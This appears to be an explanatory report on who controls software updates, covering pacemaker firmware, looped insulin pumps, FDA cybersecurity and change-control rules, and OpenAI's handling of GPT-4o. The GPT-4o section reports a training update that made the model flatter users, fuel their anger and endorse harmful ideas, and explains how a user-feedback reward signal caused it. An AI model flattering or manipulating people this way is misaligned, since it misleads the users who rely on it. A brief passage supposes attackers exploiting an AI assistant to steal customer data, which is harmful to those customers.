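A later case showed that refusing the update carried a risk that doctors were not discussing in 2017. Qian, Channels and colleagues (2022; summarized by Elsevier in *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks*) treated a woman whose defibrillator had shocked her twice without warning. Her home transmitter had the new software, but her defibrillator had the old firmware. The two had connected and disconnected several times in a short period. The defibrillator registered this as a possible cyberattack and switched into backup mode, in which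 it shocks any rhythm faster than 146 beats per minute. The woman had a history of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, at more than 150 beats per minute, which is above that threshold.

The doctors concluded that the defibrillator had most likely treated her ordinary arrhythmia as an emergency. They restored her settings, installed the new firmware and sent her home. This was the first reported case of its kind, and one case cannot show how often it happens. But almost 75% of the affected Abbott defibrillators had the same mismatch between new transmitter software and old firmware.

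Patients who declined the firmware still ended up with a different system, because Abbott had already changed the other half of it. Refusing an update is a stable choice only if everything the old version works with also stays the same, or if the provider tests the new parts against the old ones. Software companies constantly run into this problem, and a business that stays on an old AI model may find that the tools around it have changed.

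### Whether people should be free to keep a known flaw

Maisel and his colleagues at the FDA argued that doctors were wrong to treat cybersecurity risks as theoretical. Malicious software had already infected and disabled medical devices, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack had disrupted hospital networks around the world. They worried about a widespread incident and hoped security updates would become a routine part of care. If three-quarters of patients keep the old firmware, a flaw the manufacturer has already fixed can remain in their pacemakers until the batteries run out.

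That is a serious objection to optional updates, though it would be more persuasive if someone had been attacked. Both the flaw and the update put patients at risk. If a pacemaker failed during the update, the patient could need emergency pacing, while the FDA and Abbott would face no physical danger. When the same person faces both risks and nobody can say which is larger, it is hard to see who has a better claim to choose than the patient.

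The case for leaving the choice to patients is strongest when they get to make it. Doctors could have told every patient about the update and recorded each patient's decision. That would have dealt with the silence and inertia without forcing firmware on anyone. The question of who decides will keep coming up. In 2025 the FDA finalized recalls covering more than a million Boston Scientific pacemakers that needed a software update because of safety concerns, according to Cardiovascular Business (2025).

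The argument changes when a flaw puts other people at risk. An attacker who takes over one pacemaker harms one patient, but the US Government Accountability Office has pointed out that a compromised device on a hospital network can disrupt other devices. Many AI systems are more like the hospital device. Suppose a company keeps using an old AI assistant that has a known weakness and can read customer records and send email. An attacker who exploits the weakness can steal the customers' data or send emails that deceive strangers. The company accepted that risk but its customers didn't, so its consent can't settle whether to update the way a pacemaker patient's can.

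This gives a provider or regulator a much better reason to impose a fix on an AI system than on a pacemaker, but it doesn't justify every forced update. Someone who keeps an old chatbot because they like its personality may not be endangering anyone, and a company whose software breaks after a forced update still bears the cost of protecting other people. Sometimes a narrower measure would do. If a defibrillator could not take the new firmware, doctors could turn off its radio and leave the rest working. A provider could likewise cut off an old model's access to email and customer records while letting people keep talking to it.

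## The insulin pumps patients kept because of a flaw

Many pacemaker patients kept a known security flaw because their doctors advised against the fix or never mentioned it, but some people with type 1 diabetes deliberately sought out insulin pumps that had one. In June 2018 Doug Boss, who works in IT in Texas, met a stranger from Craigslist in a police-station parking lot to buy used insulin pumps, although he had a new one under warranty at home. He wanted a model that Medtronic had stopped making years before, because a weakness in its wireless link let people control it with their own software. His story comes from Nextgov's *People Are Clamoring to Buy Old Insulin Pumps* (2019), a reprint of Sarah Zhang's article in *The Atlantic*.

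### How the home-built systems worked

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas cannot make insulin, which controls blood sugar, and very high or very low blood sugar can be fatal. A pump worn on the body delivers insulin, and a sensor under the skin measures blood sugar. By 2014 patients could get both devices but could not connect them, so they worked out the doses themselves at every meal and whenever the sensor's alarm woke them at night.

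The flaw in the old pumps provided the missing connection by letting them accept commands from equipment that Medtronic had not authorized. Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and Scott Leibrand developed software that used the flaw, and in 2015 they released the code free as OpenAPS. It runs on a small computer that receives the sensor's readings, predicts the wearer's glucose and adjusts the pump's insulin delivery every five minutes. Another group wrote Loop, which runs on an iPhone. Users called the practice looping. With both systems they still had to tell the software when they were eating, but many could sleep through the night for the first time in years.

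The software that chose the dose ran on the user's own phone or computer, so users could rewrite it or go back to an earlier version whenever they liked. Medtronic had never offered them this control. They got it through a security flaw that an attacker could also use, so fixing the flaw would have taken it away. Experienced loopers warned newcomers against old pumps whose software no longer had the flaw.

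### A recall without a repair

The weakness was publicly known by 2011, when Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, made headlines by taking control of his own pump. Medtronic changed its later pumps but recalled nothing, according to the user blog Diabettech's *Inside the Medtronic recall. What should we make of it?* Other researchers later spent months pressing Medtronic and regulators for a fix, then built an app to demonstrate the danger.

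On June 27, 2019, Medtronic and the FDA warned the public that someone nearby could make certain Medtronic insulin pumps deliver too much insulin or none. The recall covered the MiniMed 508 and the MiniMed Paradigm series, although some Paradigm models were affected only if they had older software, according to the FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019). The FDA knew of no patients harmed this way. The American Hospital Association (2019) reported that an estimated 4,000 Americans used the pumps.

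Abbott had written new firmware for its pacemakers, but Mulero (2019) reported in *FDA Warns of Cyber Risk With Medtronic Insulin Pumps* that Medtronic could not adequately fix these pumps with software, so the only remedy was a different pump. Medtronic's *URGENT FIELD SAFETY NOTIFICATION* advised American patients to ask their clinicians about a newer model such as the MiniMed 670G, and told everyone to avoid software the company had not authorized. Customers under warranty could swap their pump for a 670G. Medtronic's exchange terms let everyone else pay $399 for a refurbished 670G or buy a new pump through their insurer. Most loopers had old pumps that were out of warranty, so they would have had to pay.

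Medtronic wrote to the people in its records, who probably included few of those who had bought a pump on Craigslist. It wrote again on January 4, 2023, according to the FDA's recall record. The next day it updated its security bulletin (Medtronic, 2019) to recommend the 770G instead.

Nobody could force patients to hand over their pumps, and the FDA doesn't seem to have wanted to. Diabettech, summarizing an article in *Wired*, reports that an FDA representative called a full recall impractical and counterproductive because loopers relied on these pumps. Yet in the same year the agency warned people not to use unapproved devices or dosing algorithms, according to The Hospitalist (2022).

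### Why loopers turned down the replacement

The 670G that Medtronic offered also adjusted insulin automatically, and the FDA had approved it in 2016. But it worked only with Medtronic's own sensor and software, and loopers told Zhang they wanted to choose their sensor and have more say over their target glucose level.

They also judged the risks differently from the FDA. Boss thought it very unlikely that anyone would hack his pump. He could easily forget to enter a cup of coffee, though, and his software could correct for that. Jeremy Pettus, a doctor who treats diabetes and has it himself, used to keep apple juice by the bed in case his blood sugar fell overnight. After he started looping, his wife noticed that they had stopped buying it. For them, switching to the safer pump would have meant giving up a daily benefit to avoid a kind of attack that nobody had reported.

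The replacement, the 670G, also had faults. In 2019 Medtronic began recalling 600-series pumps, the line that includes the 670G, because a damaged ring could keep the insulin reservoir from locking into place (Medtronic, 2021). In 2022 the 670G was also found to have a wireless security risk, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*.

Some users suspected that Medtronic wanted to push them toward its next product. Diabettech raises this possibility but concedes that Medtronic and the FDA had little choice but to announce the attack once researchers had demonstrated it. That explanation seems more likely. In the patient forum discussion *FDA warns of security risks in certain Medtronic insulin pumps*, one user doubted that many loopers, if any, would follow the warning.

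### What the trials found

When loopers were making these choices, they had little evidence beyond one another's stories and a small study or two. The best evidence came later, from a randomized trial called CREATE, which Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022) reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*. In the trial, 44 people received an open-source system and 53 received a pump and a sensor that did not communicate with each other. Of the 97 participants, 48 were children aged 7 to 15 and the rest were aged 16 to 70. The Hospitalist reported that most had never used automated delivery.

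The researchers measured the share of time each person's glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter, the usual target range. From the start of the 24-week trial to its last two weeks, that share rose from 61.2% to 71.2% in the open-source group and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the groups was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or about 3 hours and 21 minutes a day. Children and adults benefited about equally.

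Two people left the open-source group because of connection problems. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycemia (dangerously low blood sugar) or diabetic ketoacidosis (a buildup of acid in the blood from lack of insulin). This is reassuring, but the trial was too small to reveal much about rare severe events. Even if 2% of users had one over 24 weeks, there would be about a 40% chance that nobody in a group of 44 did.

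Lewis helped to run a trial of an algorithm she had helped to invent, and participants knew which system they had, but such a large difference in sensor readings is hard to attribute to enthusiasm. CREATE did not use recalled pumps, which is a bigger limitation for people who have one. Participants had a new Korean-made DANA-i pump, an up-to-date sensor and a modified version of AndroidAPS, which runs the OpenAPS algorithm on an Android phone. The trial shows that the algorithm works well, but not that a ten-year-old Medtronic pump is reliable. At least one looper wrapped hers in packing tape to keep sweat out.

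CREATE also did not compare open-source systems with commercial automated ones. *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) reports that a 20-person trial of AndroidAPS produced results similar to those of commercial systems and raised no safety concerns, but each person used it for only four weeks.

People who had built their own systems gained less than CREATE's participants. Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021) followed 558 new Loop users for six months in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, and the users' time in range rose from 67% to 73%. These users were not typical patients. They were already managing their diabetes well, so they had less room to improve. Their average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over the previous few months, was 6.8% at the start, and doctors commonly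 ask adults to aim for less than 7%.

More recent trials tested whether people could stop telling the software about meals. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) reviews two of them. In Pancreas4ALL, 16 teenagers at a camp spent about 80% of the time in range with or without announcing meals, though they used each method for only three days. The CLOSE IT trial ran for 12 weeks after a practice period. In its preliminary results, adults who stopped announcing meals spent 66% of the time in range, compared with 69% for those who continued, which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

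Lal and colleagues also cite an international consensus statement that open-source systems are safe and effective, and that clinicians and patients should decide together about using them. Several of them also helped write the statement, and Lewis helped write the review. The field is small, and the people who assess these systems often built or championed them.

### Tidepool Loop and the way back into regulation

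In 2018, a diabetes nonprofit called Tidepool began seeking FDA clearance for Loop, according to DiabetesWise. The FDA announced the clearance on January 24, 2023, for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes, according to the American College of Physicians in *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing in type 1 diabetes* (2023). Patients need a prescription, a compatible sensor, and a pump designed to take instructions from other companies' software.

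Finding a pump manufacturer to work with had replaced the FDA as Tidepool's main obstacle. Medtronic and Tidepool gave up their joint development, and Insulet, which makes the Omnipod pump, concentrated on its own automated system. Tidepool told T1D Exchange that it had agreed with the FDA on a set of steps for adding new pumps and sensors without another submission. But it still needed manufacturers willing to take part, and each of them could sell a competing product.

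According to Tidepool, patients in 2026 could get Tidepool Loop only as part of a licensed product, most recently Sequel Med Tech's twiist system. The nonprofit was still asking people on its website to register their interest in the app itself. Bellini (2026) reported in *Diabetes Dialogue* that in October twiist was also cleared for type 2 diabetes.

Patients' own code has therefore reached people who would never have assembled a system themselves. They get a product that a regulator has reviewed and a company to call when it fails. They also depend on that company for updates, and anyone who wants to change the algorithm still has to use an uncleared version.

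### Should patients hold this power?

Loopers make about the strongest case there could be for letting users control updates. They knew things about their own meals, sleep and exercise that no manufacturer could know, and OpenAPS has more adjustable settings than any other system, according to Lal and colleagues. They also got improvements early. As of January 2026, no commercial system was cleared for use without meal announcements, but some OpenAPS users had gone without them for years. That October, Bellini described the first human results, from a trial with 24 adults, for MiniMed Vivera, a commercial algorithm that may work without meal announcements. Loopers also wrote new features for pumps that Medtronic had discontinued, whereas Argus II patients never got the upgrades they were waiting for.

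However, loopers were not fully independent, because they could improve the software but could not make another pump. Boss kept spares, and another looper watched soldering videos after something broke. The Edison, the small computer that OpenAPS first relied on, went out of production too. Loopers who use an iPhone also depend on Apple. In a mirrored copy of its *Version Updates* page, the volunteer group Loop and Learn tells users to turn off automatic updates and treat the phone as a medical device, while volunteers test each new version of Apple's software.

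Many people without a technical background have built looping systems, Lal and colleagues write in reply to critics who often say that looping suits only people with technical skills. They argue that willingness to spend time on setup and maintenance matters more. CREATE partly supports them, since beginners did well, but with help from a research team. A commentary quoted by the American College of Physicians in *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023) points out that a patient at home needs a clinician who will learn an unapproved system.

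It was also unclear whether responsibility for a fatal dose would fall on the patient, the doctor who had helped, or a volunteer who had written the code. Oliver, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Open source automated insulin delivery*, wrote that the legal and risk frameworks for these systems were undefined. Two of the five who wrote the paper worked for device companies, but they were right that patients and doctors had little guidance.

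Open-source projects record faults and repairs in public, which is more than most manufacturers do. But they have no dedicated support line, so users rely on one another. One mother spent two hours on the phone with one of the creators of OpenAPS. Few companies would offer that, but the creator was free to stop answering at any time.

On balance, loopers had a good case for keeping their pumps, because they understood the flaw, would bear most of the risk themselves, and could measure the benefit. The case is harder to make when parents choose for a child. Erica Potter imported a pump from North Africa for her eight-year-old daughter because no compatible model was on sale in the United States. But parents already decide how much insulin a young child gets, and dosing by hand is dangerous too.

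### Running a model oneself

Someone who runs an open-weight AI model on their own computer has much the same control as a looper, and is less likely to lose it. The developer published the weights on purpose, so the user does not need a security flaw to control the model, and a broken computer is easier to replace than a discontinued pump. The user can keep one version for as long as they like, rewrite its instructions, train it further on their own examples, and restore the original if the result is worse.

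Users usually can't repeat the original training, which takes far more computing power than running the finished model. No one has to send them a fix when a new weakness is found. Other people may step in, as they did with OpenMoxie, which has kept a children's robot working since its maker ran out of money, but users can't count on that.

A model is also harder to repair than a dosing algorithm. Loopers can read the code that sets the dose and look for the faulty line, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can check that way. If a looper's new version works badly, they will see it in their glucose readings within hours. A business can test a model against a list of requirements, but a person who has altered an AI companion has no comparable measure of whether they made it better or worse.

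## What US law requires of medical device makers after sale

When Abbott released its pacemaker firmware in 2017, Congress had not yet given device makers a specific duty to fix security flaws in products they had already sold. It did so on December 29, 2022, by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the law under which the FDA regulates medical devices. The section took effect 90 days later. It covers only security, so a company can comply with it and still leave patients without spare parts, new features or phone support.

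### The duties in section 524B

The binding text is the U.S. Code section *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*. It applies to any "cyber device," meaning one that can connect to the internet, has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats, and contains software its maker validated, installed or authorized.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) applies the internet condition to any device that could get online by any route, whether or not its maker intended it to. Bluetooth, a USB port, or the magnetic link a clinic uses to program an implant is enough. On that reading, a new pacemaker qualifies, and a new Argus II probably would too, since clinicians adjusted it from a laptop.

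A company that applies to sell a cyber device must:

1. give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with security flaws after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them;
2. maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and make patches available;
3. provide a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the commercial, open-source and other software components in the device;
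4. meet any further security requirements that the FDA sets by regulation.

The company must offer patches for "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" on a regular cycle and justify the cycle's length. For critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks, it must offer patches "as soon as possible out of cycle." The FDA expects a surgical robot to need a shorter cycle than a connected thermometer, although an attacker might use the thermometer to reach other devices on the same network.

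The law requires device makers to make patches available, but it doesn't require anyone to install them. If Abbott's update came out today, patients could still decline it and doctors could still fail to mention it.

When somebody finds a flaw in a component that many products share, a maker can use the inventory to look up which of its devices contain that component. Section 524B requires makers to give the inventory to the FDA. The agency recommends giving it to users as well, but the law doesn't require that.

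According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, five kinds of application trigger these duties. They include the humanitarian exemption through which Second Sight sold the Argus II, but not applications to run a trial. The section would therefore not have covered the implants of Rita Leggett and the six Orion volunteers, even if it had existed when they got them. For trials, the FDA recommends that consent forms mention cybersecurity risks and that sponsors submit the inventory. It does not specifically recommend that sponsors submit a plan for handling flaws discovered later.

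### What the FDA recommends beyond the law

The FDA reissued its main cybersecurity guidance on February 3, 2026. The changes were minor and mostly aligned it with new quality-management rules, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026). Every page of the guidance is marked "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations," and the FDA explains that it uses "should" for suggestions, not requirements.

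A company that ignores these suggestions still takes a risk, because the FDA also decides whether it may sell the device. The agency gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. If the maker's data did not resolve this concern, the FDA would probably refuse clearance. The agency has much less leverage over a company that has already sold its devices and has nothing new to submit.

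Much of the advice is about building devices that can still be updated years later. Makers should leave spare storage and processing power for future patches, work out what happens if an update stops halfway, and be able to send security fixes separately from new features. They should also keep the tools they used to build and test the original software. Second Sight lost most of the people who could have changed the Argus II, and preserved tools would at least have given a successor a starting point.

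The FDA also recommends that makers track how long a patch takes to reach every device in use, as far as they know. Abbott would not say publicly how many pacemaker patients had received its update. Under this recommendation, makers would give the FDA such figures in applications and annual reports, though patients might never see them.

Some of the advice strengthens the maker's control over the device. The device should accept only software and commands from authenticated sources, and makers should not allow a return to an older version "unless absolutely necessary for safety reasons." That exception would cover Abbott's staff restoring the old firmware after failed updates. But following the advice on authentication would block the loopers' software.

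For each component in the inventory, makers should tell the FDA whether its supplier still maintains it and when support will end. An implant can outlast the support for some of its software. The FDA therefore asks makers to plan how they would update or replace such a component, and suggests they arrange to obtain its source code if the supplier ends support early.

Before a maker ends support, it should tell users how responsibility for the remaining risk will pass to them and that the risk will probably grow. A hospital can take an unsupported machine off its network, but a patient with an unsupported implant can do very little. The FDA acknowledges this difficulty by asking makers to consider whether a user, who may be a patient, could take on that responsibility. Advance notice would still have helped Argus II patients such as Ross Doerr.

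The advice on decommissioning covers erasing confidential data and software from a device before disposal. That is useful to a hospital discarding old equipment, but not to Barbara Campbell, whose implant no longer works but is still in her eye.

### Which fixes need no new approval

If every patch needed a full FDA review, known flaws would stay open for months. The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) addresses this problem and also covers devices that were already on the market. A maker first judges how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt. It then has to classify the risk as controlled, meaning acceptably low, or uncontrolled.

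Patches for controlled risks count as routine. Makers typically need no review before releasing them and generally do not have to report them under the FDA's rules on corrections and removals. A fix that significantly changes the device's design may still need clearance. Changing the operating system, for example, could affect functions unrelated to security.

The FDA illustrates the difference with two devices that each have an unused communication port left open. The first device's design prevents anyone from installing firmware remotely, so closing the port is a routine patch. On the second, an attacker could install unauthorized firmware and interfere with how it works. That risk is uncontrolled, and the maker has to deal with it.

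Makers must report uncontrolled risks to the FDA, but the agency does not intend to enforce this requirement if four conditions hold. First, nobody is known to have died or suffered serious harm because of the flaw. Second, within 30 days of learning about it, the maker tells customers, identifies interim protections and draws up a plan. Third, the maker distributes a tested fix within 60 days. Fourth, the maker belongs to an organization through which companies share threat information.

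Companies took much longer than these deadlines allow in earlier cases. Abbott released its pacemaker firmware a year after the Muddy Waters report, and Medtronic recalled its insulin pumps eight years after Jay Radcliffe publicly took control of his own. A company that misses the 60-day deadline loses its exemption from reporting. If it never deals with the risk, the FDA may treat the device as violating the Act.

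Rushing a fix can also hurt patients. The FDA says that a protective measure should not put the device's safety at greater risk than the original flaw did. Abbott's patients had to weigh the risk of the fix against the risk of the flaw.

### Approving changes before anyone makes them

Retraining an AI model changes how a device performs its medical function, which a security patch is not supposed to do. Makers normally need new permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is inconvenient for software that they could improve every few months with new data. They can avoid these repeated requests with a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA approves a list of future changes, and the tests each must pass, when it approves the device.

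Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act provides the legal basis for predetermined change control plans. A maker with a plan can update its software without a new application for each covered change (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The current guidance on using these plans for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), and the December 2024 version sets out the procedure in detail.

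The maker first describes each change it intends to make. The FDA wants only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test, so "we will improve the model" would be too vague. A modification protocol then states how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance and deliver the update, and what results count as a pass. Finally, an impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change and how the tests would control the risks.

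The FDA reviews all this as part of the device application. If it cannot accept the plan, the maker can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorized. Once a plan is in force, the maker checks before each update whether the change is on the list and whether it followed the protocol in making the change. If both are true, it records the change and releases it; otherwise, it will probably need a new submission.

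### An example with an X-ray reader

Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in adults' chest X-rays. Its plan allows it to retrain the model on new images. To pass, a retrained model must find at least 93% of collapsed lungs overall, and at least 90% on each type of X-ray machine. The company tests it on 1,000 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, from hospitals that supplied no training images. (A real plan would also limit false alarms.)

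| Machine | X-rays | Found by current model | Found by retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 820 | 774 (94.4%) | 792 (96.6%) |
| Portable | 180 | 166 (92.2%) | 158 (87.8%) |
| All | 1,000 | 940 (94.0%) | 950 (95.0%) |

The retrained model is better overall and would have passed if the only floor were for overall performance. It fails because it misses too many collapsed lungs in images from portable machines. Hospitals often use these machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the update would have made the software worse for some of the people who need it most.

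The company can keep the current model, or gather more portable X-rays and try again. If it releases the retrained model anyway, it departs from its plan, which would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under the Act. The FDA could respond with a seizure or an injunction. The company also generally can't lower the floor to 85% without a new submission, because that would change the plan.

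Even a clear floor can be disputed, because with 180 portable X-rays the measured rate could be off by about five percentage points in either direction. The plan should therefore say whether the floor applies to the measured rate or to the bottom of that range. It also needs a rule about retries, because a company that keeps retraining and testing on the same 1,000 images may eventually pass by luck.

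Now suppose the company also trains the model to find lung tumors. This change is outside the plan, however good the results are, because the FDA reviewed a tool for finding collapsed lungs. Reading children's X-rays would be outside it too. Both would be new uses, so the company would have to apply again.

Another rule limits how far devices can drift through a series of approved changes. Makers bring many devices to market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the maker of the new device must compare it with the version the FDA originally authorized, not one since altered under the plan. The maker can use an altered version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

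This arrangement gives users information but not much power. The FDA recommends that makers disclose the plan on the label and update the label to describe what has changed and how well the device now performs. But a hospital that preferred the earlier model gets no right to keep it. The plan also lets the maker carry out the listed improvements but does not require them. Terry Byland would have been no more entitled to Second Sight's "virtual electrodes" if the company had put them in an approved plan.

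### Older devices and bankrupt makers

Section 524B applies when a company submits an application, so it does not by itself cover the many devices that the FDA authorized earlier. Congress stated that the section leaves the FDA's existing powers over the safety of those devices intact. The new duties apply to an older device if its maker needs permission for a modification. The FDA requires less paperwork when the change is unlikely to affect security, such as a new way of sterilizing the device, but the maker still has to supply a plan and an inventory. A company avoids these duties if it leaves an old device unchanged, so the section gives companies a slight incentive to neglect older devices.

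Unlike EU rules for many connected products, the section also doesn't set a number of years for which patches must continue. A maker has to say how it will handle flaws but can largely choose when to end support. The FDA might be able to set a minimum through its power to add security requirements by regulation. It would be harder to use that power to make a company supply batteries or replacement glasses, because they have little to do with security.

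Other parts of the Act do not fill this gap. Section 518 lets the FDA order a recall when a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, but the FDA cannot order devices recalled from individual patients. A recall also would not help someone like Jeroen Perk, who wanted his device to keep working. Section 506J requires makers of certain critical devices to warn the FDA before they stop production, but only during or ahead of a public health emergency. The warning may give hospitals time to look for alternatives, but the section does not require anyone to keep making the device.

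The rules are weakest when the maker runs out of money. The FDA recommends contingency plans in case a supplier goes out of business, and it mentions source code escrow, in which an independent third party holds a copy of the code. These measures are meant to keep the manufacturer in control of the code throughout the device's life. Section 524B does not require the manufacturer to set aside money for patches, find a successor, or arrange for anyone else to get the code if the manufacturer itself fails.

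A company with no staff can't write a patch, even if the law requires one, and has little reason to fear an injunction. Its patients would need someone else to have the code, the signing keys, permission to change the device, and money. A maker could arrange most of that while it was still solvent. The FDA has the best chance of insisting on it before the first sale, when the company badly wants approval.

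### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The X-ray example works because the software has one job, the correct answers are known, and the company can list the kinds of machine and patient the software must handle. But people use a chatbot to write code, draft letters, ask about symptoms and have company. Its provider could set a minimum performance level for each of a hundred tasks and still make the product worse at something it never thought to test, much as Anthropic's first tests missed the harm from its 100-word limit on Claude Code's answers.

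The other difficulty is that no US regulator approves a general-purpose model before release. A provider can publish its own tests and minimum scores, which would be better than nothing. But if a new model fails, the provider can lower the minimum without anyone's permission.

Other parts of the medical device system are easier to apply to AI products. An inventory of an AI product could list the model version, system instructions, filters and routing rules in use on a given day. This would help users find out what had changed, but not predict how the product would behave.

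The FDA's advice to separate security fixes from new features is also attractive for AI systems, since people could then accept a fix without accepting a new personality. Developers can do this with filters and instructions, but it is harder with a model's weights, because training that corrects one fault can also alter other behavior.

When a company builds a medical device on another company's hosted model, the FDA's recommendations on outside software would presumably apply, so the device maker should know when support for the model will end and how to replace it. OpenAI promises developers six months' notice, and in that time the device maker might have to choose a new model, test it and get it through the FDA. If the provider changed the model without telling anyone, the device would no longer be the one the FDA had reviewed, and its maker might not know. Using a fixed, dated version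 of the model would protect the maker only until the provider retired that version.

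## GPT-4o: changed, withdrawn, restored and retired

OpenAI needed no regulator's approval to change or withdraw GPT-4o, a model that many ChatGPT users became attached to. In less than ten months, the company changed the model in a way that made it flatter people, undid the change, removed the model from ChatGPT, restored it for paying users, and then retired it. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from its release in May 2024, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. No other model held that position for longer, except possibly the original ChatGPT model. Because GPT-4o was the default, most people who got used to it had never picked it.

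### The flattering update and its rollback

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful ideas. By Sunday OpenAI had recognized a problem. Late that night it changed the system instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

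The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and some other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone.

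Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. It released the model because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. ChatGPT's users could not refuse the update or the rollback. But the rollback is the best argument for central control in any of these cases. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and OpenAI repaired the product for all of them within about a day. By contrast, Abbott's pacemaker firmware had reached only about a quarter of eligible devices after more than four years.

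Afterwards OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, to let some volunteers try new versions early, and to hold back a model whose personality seemed wrong even if its test scores were good. It did not offer users a way to stay on the old version when the next update came.

### Withdrawn in August, back for people who paid

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to Wu, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users who had grown fond of the model protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Nairametrics (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, assured them of ample notice before any future retirement.

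OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. These are good reasons to give people more time, but they apply equally to people who don't pay. A lonely person on the free plan may depend on a model more than a subscriber who uses it to write slogans. OpenAI brought the model back for those who could pay, but ability to pay is a poor guide to who would be hurt by losing it.

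The restored access was also more limited than before, because from September ChatGPT's safety router could override subscribers' choice of GPT-4o. People who valued the model mainly for emotional conversations could no longer be sure that it would reply when they selected it.

OpenAI also tried to reproduce in newer models what people had liked about GPT-4o. It says their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave users a choice of styles, including "Friendly", and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. But according to Fortune (2026), many of GPT-4o's remaining users did not feel the same rapport with GPT-5.2, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails that discouraged the sort of relationship they had built. OpenAI regarded those guardrails as an improvement, so adjusting the model's warmth was unlikely to satisfy both sides.

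### Fifteen days' notice

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that the improvements were now in place, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people used.

OpenAI didn't say how many people that was. Fortune put it at about 100,000 by taking 0.1% of an estimated 100 million daily users. The same percentage of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported the previous spring would be 500,000. Both numbers leave out people who used GPT-4o once or twice a week. OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers, so its share among people who could choose it must have been higher than 0.1%.

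Even the lower estimate is more than 250 times the number of people known to have received an Argus II. Most of the people in that estimate had much less to lose than a patient with an implant, but it is easy to forget that such a small percentage refers to people.

OpenAI let organizations on its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until April 3, seven weeks after individual subscribers lost access to it.

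### What developers got

Developers who use GPT-4o through the API have kept access longer than ChatGPT users. OpenAI now lists January 14, 2027, as the last day for the two remaining dated versions of the main model, eleven months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. The table shows how much notice OpenAI gave for each of the main withdrawals, based on its published dates for developers and its announcement to ChatGPT users.

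| Where people used GPT-4o | Announced | End of access | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individual subscribers | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| API, the version that followed ChatGPT's | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 91 days |
| API, the version from May 2024 | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 184 days |
| API, the versions from August and November 2024 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 days |

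Moving to the API was only a partial solution for ChatGPT users attached to GPT-4o, even those with the technical skill to do it. The API version that tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o was removed four days after the model was retired from ChatGPT. In March 2025 OpenAI had said it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated model, but according to Wu it never released a dated version matching the later GPT-4o. Users who wanted the GPT-4o they had known in 2025 were left with versions fixed in November 2024 or earlier.

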